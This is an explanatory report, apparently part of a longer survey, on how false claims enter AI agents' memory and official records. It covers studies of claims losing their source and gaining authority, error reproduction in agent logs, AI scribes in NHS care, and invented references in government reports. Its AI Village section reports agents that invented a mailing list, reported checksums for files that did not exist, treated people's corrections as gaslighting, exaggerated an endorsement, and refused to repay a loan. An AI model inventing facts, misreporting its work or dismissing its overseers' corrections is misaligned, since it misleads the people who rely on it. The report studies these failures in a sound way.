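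In Kwon's study, the agents made correct decisions again once they could check a second source, a company directory that listed Alice's true clearance. Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Llama each got all 30 decisions right without escalating any. The agents also granted legitimate requests when the memory and the directory agreed. According to Kwon, they followed the directory even when the memory appeared as a plain fact with no warning.

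The test made this easy for the agents, because the directory was always right and the prompt called it authoritative and told them to check the memory against it. The result shows that agents can use a reliable second source when they know which one to trust. It leaves open what they would do if the directory were out of date or if somebody had filled it in from the same mistaken note.

Kwon also tried to fix the problem at the writing stage by adding an instruction to keep any hedge or attribution in the stored sentence. On remarks with real hedges, wrong grants fell from 45% to 10% and escalations rose from 35% to 70%. Confident statements from good sources stayed confident, and the agent still acted on them. The instruction can't protect against a confidently stated lie, because the lie is stored with the same confidence.

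All these figures come from a small number of situations that Kwon built by hand, so they can't be used to estimate how often real agents make such mistakes. Kwon deliberately made most of the decisions depend on one stored claim so that the effect of the memory would be visible, whereas a real access system would normally consult a directory. Kwon also concedes that if a company's policy is to grant access based on stored clearance, the agent would only be following that policy.

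### Losing a source and gaining status

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of agents that update their own memory and skills, distinguishes losing track of where a claim came from from giving the claim too much authority. It calls the first "provenance loss", which can happen without anybody treating the claim as more certain. It uses "laundering" for cases where the rewritten claim then appears to have a stronger role than its origin justifies. The survey adds that a system can also give a claim too much authority when its source is known.

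For example, a user might ask for short answers in one project. A summary turns this request into a general preference if it leaves out the project, and into a rule if it leaves out the uncertainty. Either summary could still correctly name the user as the source, so restoring the source would not be enough to repair it. This is one reason systems that record where a claim came from may also need to record what it can be used for.

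Mao and colleagues measured both changes in conversations where users made doubtful claims. One user insisted that throwing things away is never the answer to clutter. The agent saved a preference for keeping everything, and in a new chat it wrote a guide that told the user's clients to catalogue every item. In 38.8% of the annotated runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had, and in 25.0% it dropped the attribution. In at least 13.8% of runs, the claim gained authority even though the note kept the attribution.

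Saving the claim was also associated with worse answers later. The agents relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where they had saved it and 35.6% of runs where they hadn't. The newest models tested, including GPT-6 Sol, relied on it less often, but the gap remained, at 40.8% and 16.8%.

Zhan and colleagues designed their test to separate a claim's content from its status. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations in which the same claim came once from the user and once from a source with no authority to settle it, such as an outside report. A model then consolidated each conversation into memory. They tested seven models with seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most adapted from real products. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model gave at least some claims a status that their source didn't justify.

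On average, the models left out 74.0% of the claims from unsuitable sources, kept 8.2% with the right status and upgraded 17.8%. They upgraded about two thirds of the claims they didn't leave out. A memory system that remembers more could make this worse. Under the simplest instructions, the share of upgrades rose from 21.6% to 55.8% when Zhan and colleagues required the models to keep the claim.

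When the text didn't mention a source, the agents that read the stored claims took the forbidden action about as often as the permitted one. Naming the source in the text lowered the rate of forbidden actions only from 50.3% to 40.5%, which supports Kwon's finding that agents pay little attention to where a claim came from. Explicitly labelling what each claim could authorise lowered the rate to 5.8%.

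These tests all use conversations that researchers designed to contain weak or doubtful claims. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon found that 11 of 20 bad notes from conversations built around hearsay had lost a hedge, a source or a similar qualification, compared with only two of 29 bad notes from real business emails. The other 27 email notes contained wrong, invented or inferred claims. For example, a model wrote that "Lynn works with Steve in logistics" after reading an email that asked the two of them whether logistics could build a report. Kwon alone labelled the email notes, and gave the same label to only 28 of 40 notes on a second pass.

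## How does one false entry spread to other records?

A wrong note can cause harm long after the first bad decision. Suppose an agent at a delivery firm writes "The address checker is unreliable" in a shared memory store, although the tool failed only once, during maintenance. Other agents may reuse that entry for months and look up every address by hand. One of them may copy the claim into a ticket or its own notes, where it remains even if somebody fixes the original. The claim can also come back when a model summarises the agents' work logs, finds that none of them uses the checker and advises against it for that reason. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction.

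### Reusing the entry

In *MemDoctor*, researchers planted 133 plausible wrong values in an agent's memory store, one at a time. Because any change to the text can alter a model's later output, they also ran a control in which they only reordered the record's sentences. How often the agent went wrong after a planted error depended heavily on what else was in the store.

In 75 cases, nothing else in memory supplied the right value, and the agent answered wrongly 71% of the time, compared with 3% in the control. In the other 58 cases, another record or a stored image still supported the right answer, and the agent answered wrongly 12% of the time, compared with 2% in the control. The false entry therefore raised the error rate by 68 percentage points when there was no other evidence and by 10 points when there was. The researchers didn't choose at random which facts had a backup, but the control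 error rates were similar, which suggests that the two sets of questions were about equally hard.

A backup helps only while it is correct. When the agent reviewed its own answers without being told they were wrong, it found no fault in two thirds of the cases with planted values, because the answers matched the record. *MemDoctor* warns that errors repeated in every record would be the hardest to find, because they would pass every check against memory.

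How long an error lasts also depends on how it passes from one exchange to the next. An assistant's wrong reply can enter its memory, and it can also change what the user asks next. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied both paths in *When Errors Become Memories*. They planted an error in the third turn of 15-turn conversations and followed it through the remaining 12. To separate the paths, they ran each conversation in four versions, with the error in the memory, in the material that shaped the user's next question, in both or in neither.

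Let $Y$ be 1 if the error turns up at a later turn and 0 if it doesn't. The first subscript stands for the memory and the second for the question, and each is either $c$ (correct) or $e$ (erroneous). The effects of the two paths are then

$$\text{memory} = E[Y_{ec}] - E[Y_{cc}], \qquad \text{question} = E[Y_{ce}] - E[Y_{cc}],$$

where $E$ is the average over conversations.

When the error was in both paths, it appeared in the next reply 58 points more often than in the clean version for one model and 64 points more often for the other. By the twelfth turn, the gaps had shrunk to 4 and 7 points. The error lasted longer in memory, and the models could still repeat it when asked directly after it had disappeared from ordinary replies. The memory path generally had the larger effect.

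The type of memory also affected whether the error lasted. The error gradually faded when the model rewrote a single memory text after every turn, but it stayed when the system kept each exchange as a separate entry. So rewriting can remove a false claim as well as the hedges on a claim, though it probably loses correct details too.

Xiao and colleagues then tried repairs. Restoring a clean memory cut the remaining effect by 70.2%, restoring the conversation cut it by 27.5%, and doing both cut it by 98.3%. This supports their finding about the paths, but users rarely have a clean copy of the memory to restore. Both models were small. The results cover only conversations in which the error had entered memory, so they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

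### The contact list that never existed

Agents in AI Village, a project run by AI Digest, copied a false entry from one another, and the case is well documented. Each agent has a computer and a memory file, and the agents talk in a group chat. In May and June 2025, their goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. Four agents did most of the work: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

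According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, which the organisers wrote, o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one named after the story, "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". The agents now had a file whose name matched the claim.

All four then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, although several people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. Opus tried to rebuild it from its mailbox and got the addresses of the agents and the project's helpdesk. Sonnet's version also included three venues, and o3 eventually added some media outlets. The agents finally accepted that there had never been a list. The event went ahead in a San Francisco park with 23 guests.

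The project's website has a second account, AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the page's summary, which carries a warning that it might contain inaccuracies. According to both the summary and the organisers, the list never existed, the false claim spread through the agents' memories, and denials from several people didn't stop the search at once. According to the summary, o3 also reported checksums (codes computed from a file's contents) for files that weren't there.

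The accounts differ on some details:

- The summary mentions hours of searching, and the organisers mention four days. These fit together, because the agents ran for only two hours a day.
- The summary puts attendance at about 25, against the organisers' 23.
- The summary has the agents discussing the list a week before the organisers ended the search for a venue. The organisers' post seems to place the list after that search.
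- The organisers write that strangers gave the guests three pizzas. The summary has two, and so does a guest whose message it quotes, so the human account isn't always the more accurate one.

The most direct evidence is a message quoted in the summary, in which Adam, one of the organisers, suggested to the agents that "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory". But Adam was referring to sign-up form responses that the agents believed they had lost, and he doesn't mention 93 contacts in the quoted message. He also sent it ten days after the date of the summary's entry about the list. The summary treats the lost responses and the list as one mistake, but the agents may have had two separate false memories, or one may have developed from the other.

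AI Digest suspects that the mix of agents made things worse. It says o3 made things up more often than the others, who tended to accept its claims and write them into their own memories. The memory system could then preserve those claims. Kozobarich, an outside observer, explains in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that after 40 actions an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and condenses the file if it gets too long. Days of searching would have given the agents many new entries about the list.

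Kozobarich also describes an incident, possibly the same one, in which agents spent a day looking for a document they had made up. When people told them it didn't exist, they took this as gaslighting. Their logs of the long search proved only that they had searched. An agent later wrote a history of the project that presented the episode as the moment when the group chose to trust its shared experience over the people in charge.

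### Claims that grow as agents copy them

A claim can also become stronger as it is copied. In a later AI Village project, the agents built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, then emailed charities about it. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that only Heifer International answered, with two rejections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof". Over dozens of emails, the claim became more exaggerated, until Claude Opus 4.1 was writing that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

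Opus had itself received one of the rejections. Its memory file contained both that rejection and Sonnet's claim, so having the right information didn't prevent the error. Copying explains only part of this, because the agents also made up users and endorsements when they promoted a puzzle game, with no false note from Sonnet to copy. They may have exaggerated because they were trying to persuade people.

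Newer models may do something similar with labels. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by floomf2653, a follower of the project, describes a case from August 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 had an unpaid loan in a prediction market's own currency. Another agent, GLM-5.2, described users' requests for repayment as a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". About half an hour later, Opus changed a line in its memory from ignoring spam to ignoring all pressure from the "loan campaign", and the next day it refused to repay. Somebody had hacked its account earlier that afternoon, so it had other reasons to be suspicious. The link between the label and the refusal is floomf2653's interpretation.

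In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) tested whether a group's false claim survives in an agent's memory. They gave 13 models 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered alone, then joined a discussion in which other agents argued, as instructed, for the same wrong answer with made-up evidence. In another version, the model answered later, alone, with only a short summary of the discussion's conclusions as its memory.

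When answering during the discussion, GPT-5 switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 27.4% of the questions it had known, but the rate was only 3.0% when it worked from the summary. The rate fell less for Claude 4 Sonnet, from 15.5% to 11.3%, and for GPT-4o, from 46.0% to 36.5%. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, it rose from 61.7% to 85.1%. In most models, then, the false claim stayed in memory but changed fewer answers.

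These results come from discussions without assigned roles. In a second set, each agent played a part such as an expert or a doubter, but the published figures for the later, summary-based answers don't add up. GPT-5 reportedly abandoned only 1.7% of its right answers, yet its error rate reportedly rose from 17.6% to 39.3%. Xu and colleagues also made the discussions deliberately one-sided by giving their agents no partner who argued for the truth. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) points out that agents can correct one another as well as spread errors.

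### Records that confirm each other

Copying also makes a false claim look better supported. Suppose an agent copies the note's line about the address checker into a ticket. A second agent, unsure about the note, searches for other evidence, finds the ticket and marks the note as confirmed. This check is circular because the ticket's claim came from the note. Human authors create the same problem when they cite one another's unsupported claims.

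Probability theory shows how large the mistake can be. Let $U$ mean that the checker really is unreliable, $n$ that the note exists and $t$ that the ticket exists. The odds in favour of $U$ after reading both are

$$\frac{P(U \mid n,t)}{P(\bar U \mid n,t)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(\bar U)} \times \frac{P(n \mid U)}{P(n \mid \bar U)} \times \frac{P(t \mid n, U)}{P(t \mid n, \bar U)},$$

where $\bar U$ means that the checker works properly. Suppose the odds start out even and such a note is four times as likely if the checker is unreliable. The note then raises the probability of $U$ from 50% to 80%. A ticket from somebody who had tested the checker independently, and whose report was equally informative, would raise it to 94%. But an agent that simply copies the note will write the same ticket whether or not the checker works. The last fraction is then 1, and the probability stays at 80%.

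Models don't reliably distinguish repeated evidence from independent evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) notes that earlier results vary with the model and the setting. In one earlier study, *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), models gave too much weight to several medical papers that drew on the same clinical trial. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* also cites work by Naphade in which paraphrased repetition could persuade a model more than separate supporting documents did. This matters for AI-written records because models usually reword the claims they copy.

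Telling a model that several reports come from one source can make it reject true claims as well as false ones. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), models judged claims about invented people after reading several identical reports. When a note explained that all the reports were reprints of one story, Gemini Pro accepted none of the false claims. But it accepted true and false claims at nearly the same rates throughout, so the note must have made it reject almost all the true ones too. The researchers also supplied the note, whereas an agent reading a wiki page and a ticket would have to work out for itself that the two share a source.

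Summaries make that harder. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studied groups of agents that all read the same feed. More than half of the rumours were still accepted when the group took a majority vote or when a judge with access to the original material reviewed the conclusions. The paper warns that as agents summarise and recirculate reports, their agreement can become easier to see than their common source. Requiring a second source for every claim can fail for the same reason, since *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found that even an exact copy could count as the second source.

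Circular checking can also lead to a correct decision, which makes it easy to overlook. Kozobarich cites a case from *Agents of Chaos*, in which Shapira, Sahil and colleagues tested agents with email and persistent memory in a live laboratory setting. Two agents rightly rejected an attempt to manipulate them, but they treated their agreement as an extra check even though both had relied on the same sign of a person's identity. If an attacker had controlled that sign, both would have been wrong.

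### Error reproduction

An error can also return without anyone copying it. Suppose the delivery firm's agents read the note about the address checker and then look up addresses by hand for three months. Their logs contain 60 successful deliveries and no use of the checker. A model that may never have seen the original note then reads the logs to draw lessons for future work and writes, "Look addresses up by hand. The team avoids the checker."

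The new advice appears to have 60 logs behind it, but none of them tests the checker. It also stays in the memory store if somebody deletes the original note. In Wang and colleagues' terms, old guidance shapes an agent's actions, the actions go into a log, and a model draws new guidance from the log. They break the chance of this happening into three factors:

$$P = q \times \alpha \times \eta.$$

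Here $q$ is the chance that a model draws on logs made under faulty guidance when it writes new guidance, $\alpha$ is the chance that the new guidance is then faulty too, and $\eta$ is the chance that the system stores it. If half of all new guidance draws on such logs, 40% of that half is faulty and the system stores everything, then 20% of new entries are faulty and draw on such logs. The formula counts these entries even if the new fault didn't come from the old one. It also covers only a single step, so it can't predict whether errors will build up over time.

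Wang and colleagues compared several memory designs on three sets of simulated tasks: household chores in ALFWorld, online shopping in WebShop and school science experiments in ScienceWorld. They used three openly available models. In each of ten rounds, each agent worked through 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on new tasks. The table gives the average success rate after the last round, over all nine combinations of model and task set.

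| What the agent could use from earlier tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a standard agent called ReAct) | 40.6% |
| Logs | 53.5% |
| Stored guidance | 49.0% |
| Logs and stored guidance | 49.3% |
| Logs, or temporary guidance drawn from them | 59.9% |

On average, every kind of memory did better than no memory, despite the paper's title. But adding stored guidance to the logs lowered success in seven of the nine combinations.

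The last row is Anti-Persistence, the design Wang and colleagues recommend. The agent keeps its logs, including whether each task succeeded. Before a new task, it either reads relevant logs directly or has a model turn them into guidance, such as a strategy from past successes or a list of mistakes to avoid. It chooses between these options based on how well each worked on similar tasks, and it discards any guidance after the task. This design had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations and needed the fewest model calls on average.

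Its lead could come partly from that choice of options, which the other designs lack. A closer comparison used temporary guidance in both versions but stored it afterwards in only one. Discarding it gave better results in all four combinations tested, by 28.0 and 12.3 points with Llama-4-Scout and by 3.3 and 6.7 points with Qwen3-Coder-Next. This is good evidence that storing guidance hurt performance in these tasks, but it doesn't show that error reproduction was the cause. The agents may have reused bad advice, or applied good advice to the wrong task.

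The evidence for the mechanism itself is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a piece of guidance if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than agents that didn't. In most of the six settings, guidance was more likely to be flagged when it came from logs of agents using other flagged guidance, with a gap of 55 points in the most extreme setting. But agents may retrieve certain guidance mainly for hard tasks, which would make both the old and the new guidance look bad. The paper also doesn't give group sizes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is consistent with error reproduction but doesn't prove it.

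Wang and colleagues also planted faulty guidance directly, in a test with 30 tasks in simulated apps. The success rate was 23% without guidance, 40% with correct guidance and 20% with faulty guidance. They measured only the immediate effect and didn't directly test whether errors reproduce. Such a test would plant a false rule, let agents work under it, delete it, and then check whether a model derives the same rule more often from those agents' logs than from the logs of agents that never saw it.

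Checking guidance before storing it had mixed results. On the shopping tasks, when GPT-5.5 vetted each new piece of guidance, the success rate of the design that used only stored guidance rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the vetted guidance to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. So stored guidance may cause problems even when it passes a strong model's check, perhaps because it doesn't fit the task.

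Discarding guidance doesn't clean the logs either, so a model that reads the delivery firm's same 60 logs next month could reach the same wrong conclusion. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, cites work by Liu and colleagues in which a bias stored in shared logs reached later agents and no level of contamination was safe. For their analysis, Wang and colleagues also tracked which stored guidance each agent had been given when it produced a log. If the model that summarises the logs had that information, it could detect that all 60 agents had read the same note about the checker.

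## What has happened when AI-written text entered official files?

Many doctors and social workers now use AI tools that listen to a conversation and draft the official note. In medicine these tools are called scribes, and The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* counts 27 different ones in England's National Health Service (NHS). The notes go into files that other professionals, who did not hear the conversation, may consult for years. The main safeguard is a rule that staff must check each draft before it is filed.

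### One note from conversation to decision

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial AI scribes. In one consultation, a patient with chest pain answered a question about allergies, but the answer was inaudible on the recording. One scribe wrote that the patient was allergic to aspirin. The test used recorded and scripted consultations, so the note never entered a real patient's file. If it had, a hospital might later have withheld aspirin from the patient during a heart attack.

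The table follows the note through the steps it would have taken in a real clinic.

| Step | Who could notice the error | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The patient and the doctor (nothing is wrong yet) | To hear the answer |
| Transcript | The doctor | The recording, or a mark where the answer is inaudible |
| Summary | Anyone who compares it with the transcript | A transcript that shows the gap |
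| Sign-off | The doctor | A clear memory of the answer, or the transcript |
| Official file | The patient or a pharmacist | Access to the note, and for the pharmacist an older record of the patient taking aspirin safely |
| Later decision | The patient or the hospital doctor | A patient well enough to answer, or that older record |

The doctor who signs the note may be the last professional who heard what the patient said. Staff who open the file later can't tell from the words "allergic to aspirin" whether the patient ever said so, and they have good reason to be cautious and believe it. By then the clinic may also have deleted the recording.

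Some errors can be detected from the file itself. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations, which a reader can recognize as a mistake if they know the appointment was by telephone. Omissions are harder to spot. In notes from 22 consultations, one scribe left out the diagnosis the doctor had given. In one of these, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included only the advice that followed, so a later doctor would have to guess the reason for it.

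### How often the drafts contain errors

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had 50 doctors compare 450 AI-drafted notes with their transcripts, sentence by sentence. GPT-4 wrote the notes in 18 rounds of 25, each with different instructions or steps. The doctors found invented content in 1.47% of the notes' sentences and judged that the notes wrongly left out 3.45% of the transcripts' sentences. They classed 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions as major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected.

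The percentages look small partly because they are per sentence, and a note had about 29 sentences. There were 84 major inventions and 286 major omissions, which makes

$$\frac{84 + 286}{450} \approx 0.82$$

major errors per note. That average includes some rounds that went badly. The best instructions produced 25 notes with two major inventions and no major omissions.

In one of the bad rounds, the model first broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from them. It made 25 major inventions and 47 major omissions, compared with 4 and 24 in a round without that step. Memory products such as mem0 similarly start by breaking text into separate facts, so the result may matter beyond medicine. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may do better.

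Asgari and colleagues all worked at Tortus AI, which makes a scribe, so they had an interest in a low figure. Fox heads Composo, which sells tools for checking AI output, and so has roughly the opposite interest.

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through the three scribes in the summer of 2026 and got 565 notes. A model searched the notes for possible errors. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of the 5,898 more important ones, and a third settled disagreements. Only 618 remained, but 31.3% of the notes contained at least one of them. Excluding invented names, sexes and dates, the figure was 24.8%. A scribe connected to the patient's record might have avoided many of those inventions.

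Many of the other errors concerned treatment. One note halved a dose of paracetamol, and another listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, instead of the ibuprofen a patient took for cramps. A heart test that the patient still had to book was recorded as done. In one consultation, a doctor suggested a thumb splint and immediately withdrew the idea, but two of the scribes recorded the splint as fitted.

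The 31.3% figure depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. Fox and colleagues gave one of the reviewing models a different instruction for 115 of the notes. They told it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, rather than to refute an error if it could. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. A hospital that asks a vendor for its error rate therefore also needs to ask what the vendor counted as an error.

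Doctors who use AI scribes report both good notes and frequent errors. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* describes an August 2025 survey of 1,003 British general practitioners, 141 of whom used an AI scribe. Of these, 55% rated the notes better than standard ones, but 32% saw errors often or always, including 14% who reported errors with significant or critical implications.

### What the signature adds

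NHS England tells patients in *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* that staff must check an AI scribe's notes and letters before adding anything to the record, and remain responsible for its accuracy.

In Great Britain, clinician review also affects whether an AI scribe is regulated as a medical device. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), by the device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, explains that a scribe is not a device if it only summarises a conversation and a clinician reviews the summary before saving it. A tool that saves notes without review and orders follow-up tests by itself is a device and has to meet the rules for one. So the ordinary scribe is not covered by those rules, partly because a clinician is supposed to catch its mistakes.

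The Royal College of Physicians has objected to this position. Earlier NHS guidance required suppliers to register their scribes as the lowest class of medical device before joining the health service's supplier list.

How much the check achieves depends on how many errors it catches. If $d$ is the share of drafts with a serious error and $c$ is the share of those that the clinician corrects, the share of signed notes with a serious error is

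$$d\,(1 - c).$$

Taylor et al. (2026) provides some evidence on $d$, the share of AI-drafted notes with significant errors. Physicians evaluated 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and found significant errors in 19 (5.3%). At that rate, if clinicians correct nine in ten of the faulty notes, a doctor who signs 100 AI-drafted notes a week files one with a significant error about every two weeks. If they correct half, the same doctor files two or three a week. The true value of $d$ may be higher, because the physicians could count only the errors they noticed.

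The evidence on $c$ is mostly indirect. Physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes in the same pilot unedited. They changed 9% of the words in a typical note, but the averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Taylor et al. can't tell from these figures whether a physician who changed little had received good drafts or had read them quickly. Some of the difference is probably taste, since a physician may rewrite a correct sentence to suit a personal style.

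Fox and colleagues showed two doctors a sample of suspected errors next to the note and the transcript, and the doctors agreed that 45 of the 46 were real, including 13 that the reviewing models had dismissed. The study didn't measure what a clinician would catch when signing a note. These doctors knew where to look, while a doctor at the end of a clinic has to find the errors first. Fox and colleagues also point out that people asked to confirm a list of errors may tend to agree.

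Software could help clinicians search for errors, but it helps least with omissions, which are the hardest to see in the note. In a companion study by the same group, models that compared a note with its transcript were good at recognising notes with added or altered content, but did little better than chance when something was missing. A method that first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note did better. Its more sensitive version caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

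### How social workers check their drafts

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of AI and data, interviewed social workers and managers about these tools between spring and autumn 2025. According to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on social care law, the Institute interviewed 39 people in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland.

Many social workers welcomed the AI tools, mainly because they saved time on paperwork. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026) writes that social workers could spend considerably more time with the people in their care, but warns of serious consequences if staff don't review the text properly.

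One error the Institute heard about was a false mention of suicidal thoughts. A later reader would have trouble disproving such an entry. If the person denies having suicidal thoughts at the next visit, a new social worker could interpret the denial in light of the false entry, either as a sign of recovery or as a reason to suspect that the person is hiding something.

The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes a passage reporting that the social workers interviewed took full responsibility for what the AI tools produced. Their views on how reliable the tools were, and on what human review should involve, varied significantly. Two signed notes in the same file may therefore have been checked to very different degrees, and a reader couldn't tell this from the signatures.

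Local authorities were doing little to find out how well AI transcription tools worked in social work. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the Institute called their approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch". Checking for false statements would miss some problems, such as care summaries that describe men's and women's needs differently.

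The interviews can't show how common any of this is, and they give only the staff's side. A social worker can't report an error they missed, though the person in the file might have recognised it at once.

### Errors that patients found

Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients, began looking into AI scribes after patients complained of errors in their medical records. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) combines 44 personal accounts with a poll of 4,039 adults. Several patients had noticed errors that the health professional had missed.

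The Next Web describes some of the watchdog's cases, which the Guardian reported in August 2026:

- A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped the word "null", and the patient was told of having the condition.
- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name.
- A summary left out a consultant's instruction that the patient should get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.
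- A note recorded that a doctor had told a patient to keep taking Prozac. The doctor hadn't prescribed it or mentioned it.

The Next Web presents these as sentences that the scribes got slightly wrong, without inventing facts. That fits the first two cases, but the Prozac instruction had no basis in the consultation. Asgari and colleagues also found reversals like the first case in their sentence-by-sentence check, and classed 56 of the 191 inventions they found as false negations.

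Patients have an advantage in checking records because they know what they said and which medicines they take, but they are less able to judge technical terms. The patient with the "null" result had no reason to doubt the letter without seeing the original test report and knowing what it meant. One person who wrote to Healthwatch spotted a wrong diagnosis because they worked in healthcare.

Patients also may not know there is anything to check. Of the 2,795 people in the poll who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% weren't aware of a scribe being used, though many of those appointments probably didn't involve one. A patient who doesn't know a scribe was used has less reason to read the note closely, and patients can't use their legal right to have a mistake corrected if they haven't seen it.

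The 44 people chose to write in, so their accounts can't show how often notes are wrong. One found a clinic letter more accurate than earlier ones. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians do.

### From a wrong file to a harmed person

These cases provide much stronger evidence of errors in files or letters than of harm from later decisions. The healthcare worker with the wrong diagnosis called the experience very traumatising, and the patient with the "null" result presumably had a bad shock too. That harm came directly from reading the text. Neither Healthwatch nor The Next Web describes a patient who then received the wrong treatment because another professional relied on the note.

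Bad decisions caused by errors in AI-written notes may be rare because clinicians ask patients about allergies and medicines again before treating them. They may also go unrecognised. To show that a note caused a bad decision, an investigator has to establish what was said in the original conversation, whether the later doctor read the relevant line of the note, and what the doctor would have done without it. If the clinic has deleted the recording, it can be impossible to establish what was said.

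Few people report problems with AI scribes. The MHRA's Yellow Card scheme collects reports of suspected problems with medicines and devices. It received only five reports about AI scribes in the 12 months to the beginning of May, according to figures from the trade journal HSJ relayed by Patient Safety Learning. The reported problems included wrongly captured information, faulty file saving and missing consent. Experts told HSJ that they had expected more reports, and that many providers don't know about the scheme or are too busy to use it.

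England's patient-safety investigator, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), has similar doubts. It says the routes for reporting incidents with AI aren't yet mature enough to give confidence that anyone is identifying new risks. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* announces an investigation into how AI scribes have contributed, or could contribute, to patient harm, with findings expected in summer 2027. Until then, the low number of reports is weak evidence that the tools are safe.

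Errors caught before they reach a file can be easier to study, because testers are looking for them. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, an assistant that searches and summarises hospital records. In April 2026, clinicians tested its discharge summaries, the documents that tell a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital. They found that the model sometimes misread doses written in prose and added them up wrongly. The developers then instructed the model to copy medication details word for word and not to calculate doses, before any wrong total had entered a patient's chart.

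The next month, the developers found a rare fault that could have let Scout answer without supporting evidence. The system's check for evidence was set to run only at the end of a helper agent's turn, but the helper could fail after it began returning material from the record. The developers moved the check to just before the final answer, and they now test before each release that Scout can't answer without evidence. They also replaced informal complaints with a reporting form inside the program. In both cases, people found the fault during testing, when they had time to compare the output with the record, which a busy doctor might not have done.

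### Invented references in government reports

Anyone can look up a reference in a published report, but outsiders usually can't check a medical or social work file. In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review by the consulting firm Deloitte of a computer system that penalises jobseekers. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that some of the works cited in the review didn't exist. The review also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

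In October 2025, the department replaced the review with a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of a contract worth about 440,000 Australian dollars. The false references and the quotation were gone, but the department kept the recommendations unchanged.

A report from a US presidential commission on children's health had a similar problem in May 2025. The news outlet NOTUS found that seven of the studies cited in the report didn't exist. The White House blamed formatting and released a corrected version, and the health department maintained that the substance was the same. Journalists also found that some of the report's links contained traces that OpenAI's tools are known to leave. The White House didn't confirm that anyone had used AI, so AI's role is less certain than in the Australian case.

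Both governments corrected the references and stood by the conclusions. That is reasonable if the conclusions rested on other evidence, such as Deloitte's own examination of the computer system. But Rudge noticed that the corrected Australian review sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones. This suggested to Rudge that the original claim hadn't come from any particular source, and that somebody had looked for support afterwards. A reader who sees only the corrected version can't tell, because the claim now has real references.

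## How can a summary mislead when each of its statements is true?

Correcting every false statement in a record, as the Australian and US governments did with their invented references, doesn't make the record fair. Suppose that the engineer in the invented meeting about refunds gave three accurate facts. In one week of February 14 refunds failed, about 2,000 others went through normally that month, and the provider charges less than its rivals. A model can write a misleading summary from these facts without getting any of them wrong. Such a summary has a slant, a one-sided effect that comes from the model's choices about what to include, what to put first and which words to use:

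- Inclusion: a summary with only the 14 failures is accurate, but a manager who reads it can't tell that more than 99% of refunds succeeded.
- Order: if the failures open the page and the other facts come at the end, a busy manager may never reach them. An agent may not either, since Claude Code, for example, automatically loads only the first part of its index of notes.
- Wording: "14 refunds failed" and "more than 99% of refunds succeeded" describe the same month, but "14 refunds failed" sounds worse.

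Since about 1980, psychologists have studied framing effects, in which presenting the same facts differently changes people's judgement (*Framing Matters*, 2026). An AI could slant a record on purpose, but it can also do so unintentionally.

### Why checking each statement misses slant

A fact-checker compares one statement with the source and decides whether it is correct. Suppose a source contains five facts in favour of renewing a contract and five against. A summary can include any combination of the ten, which makes

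$$2^{10} - 1 = 1023$$

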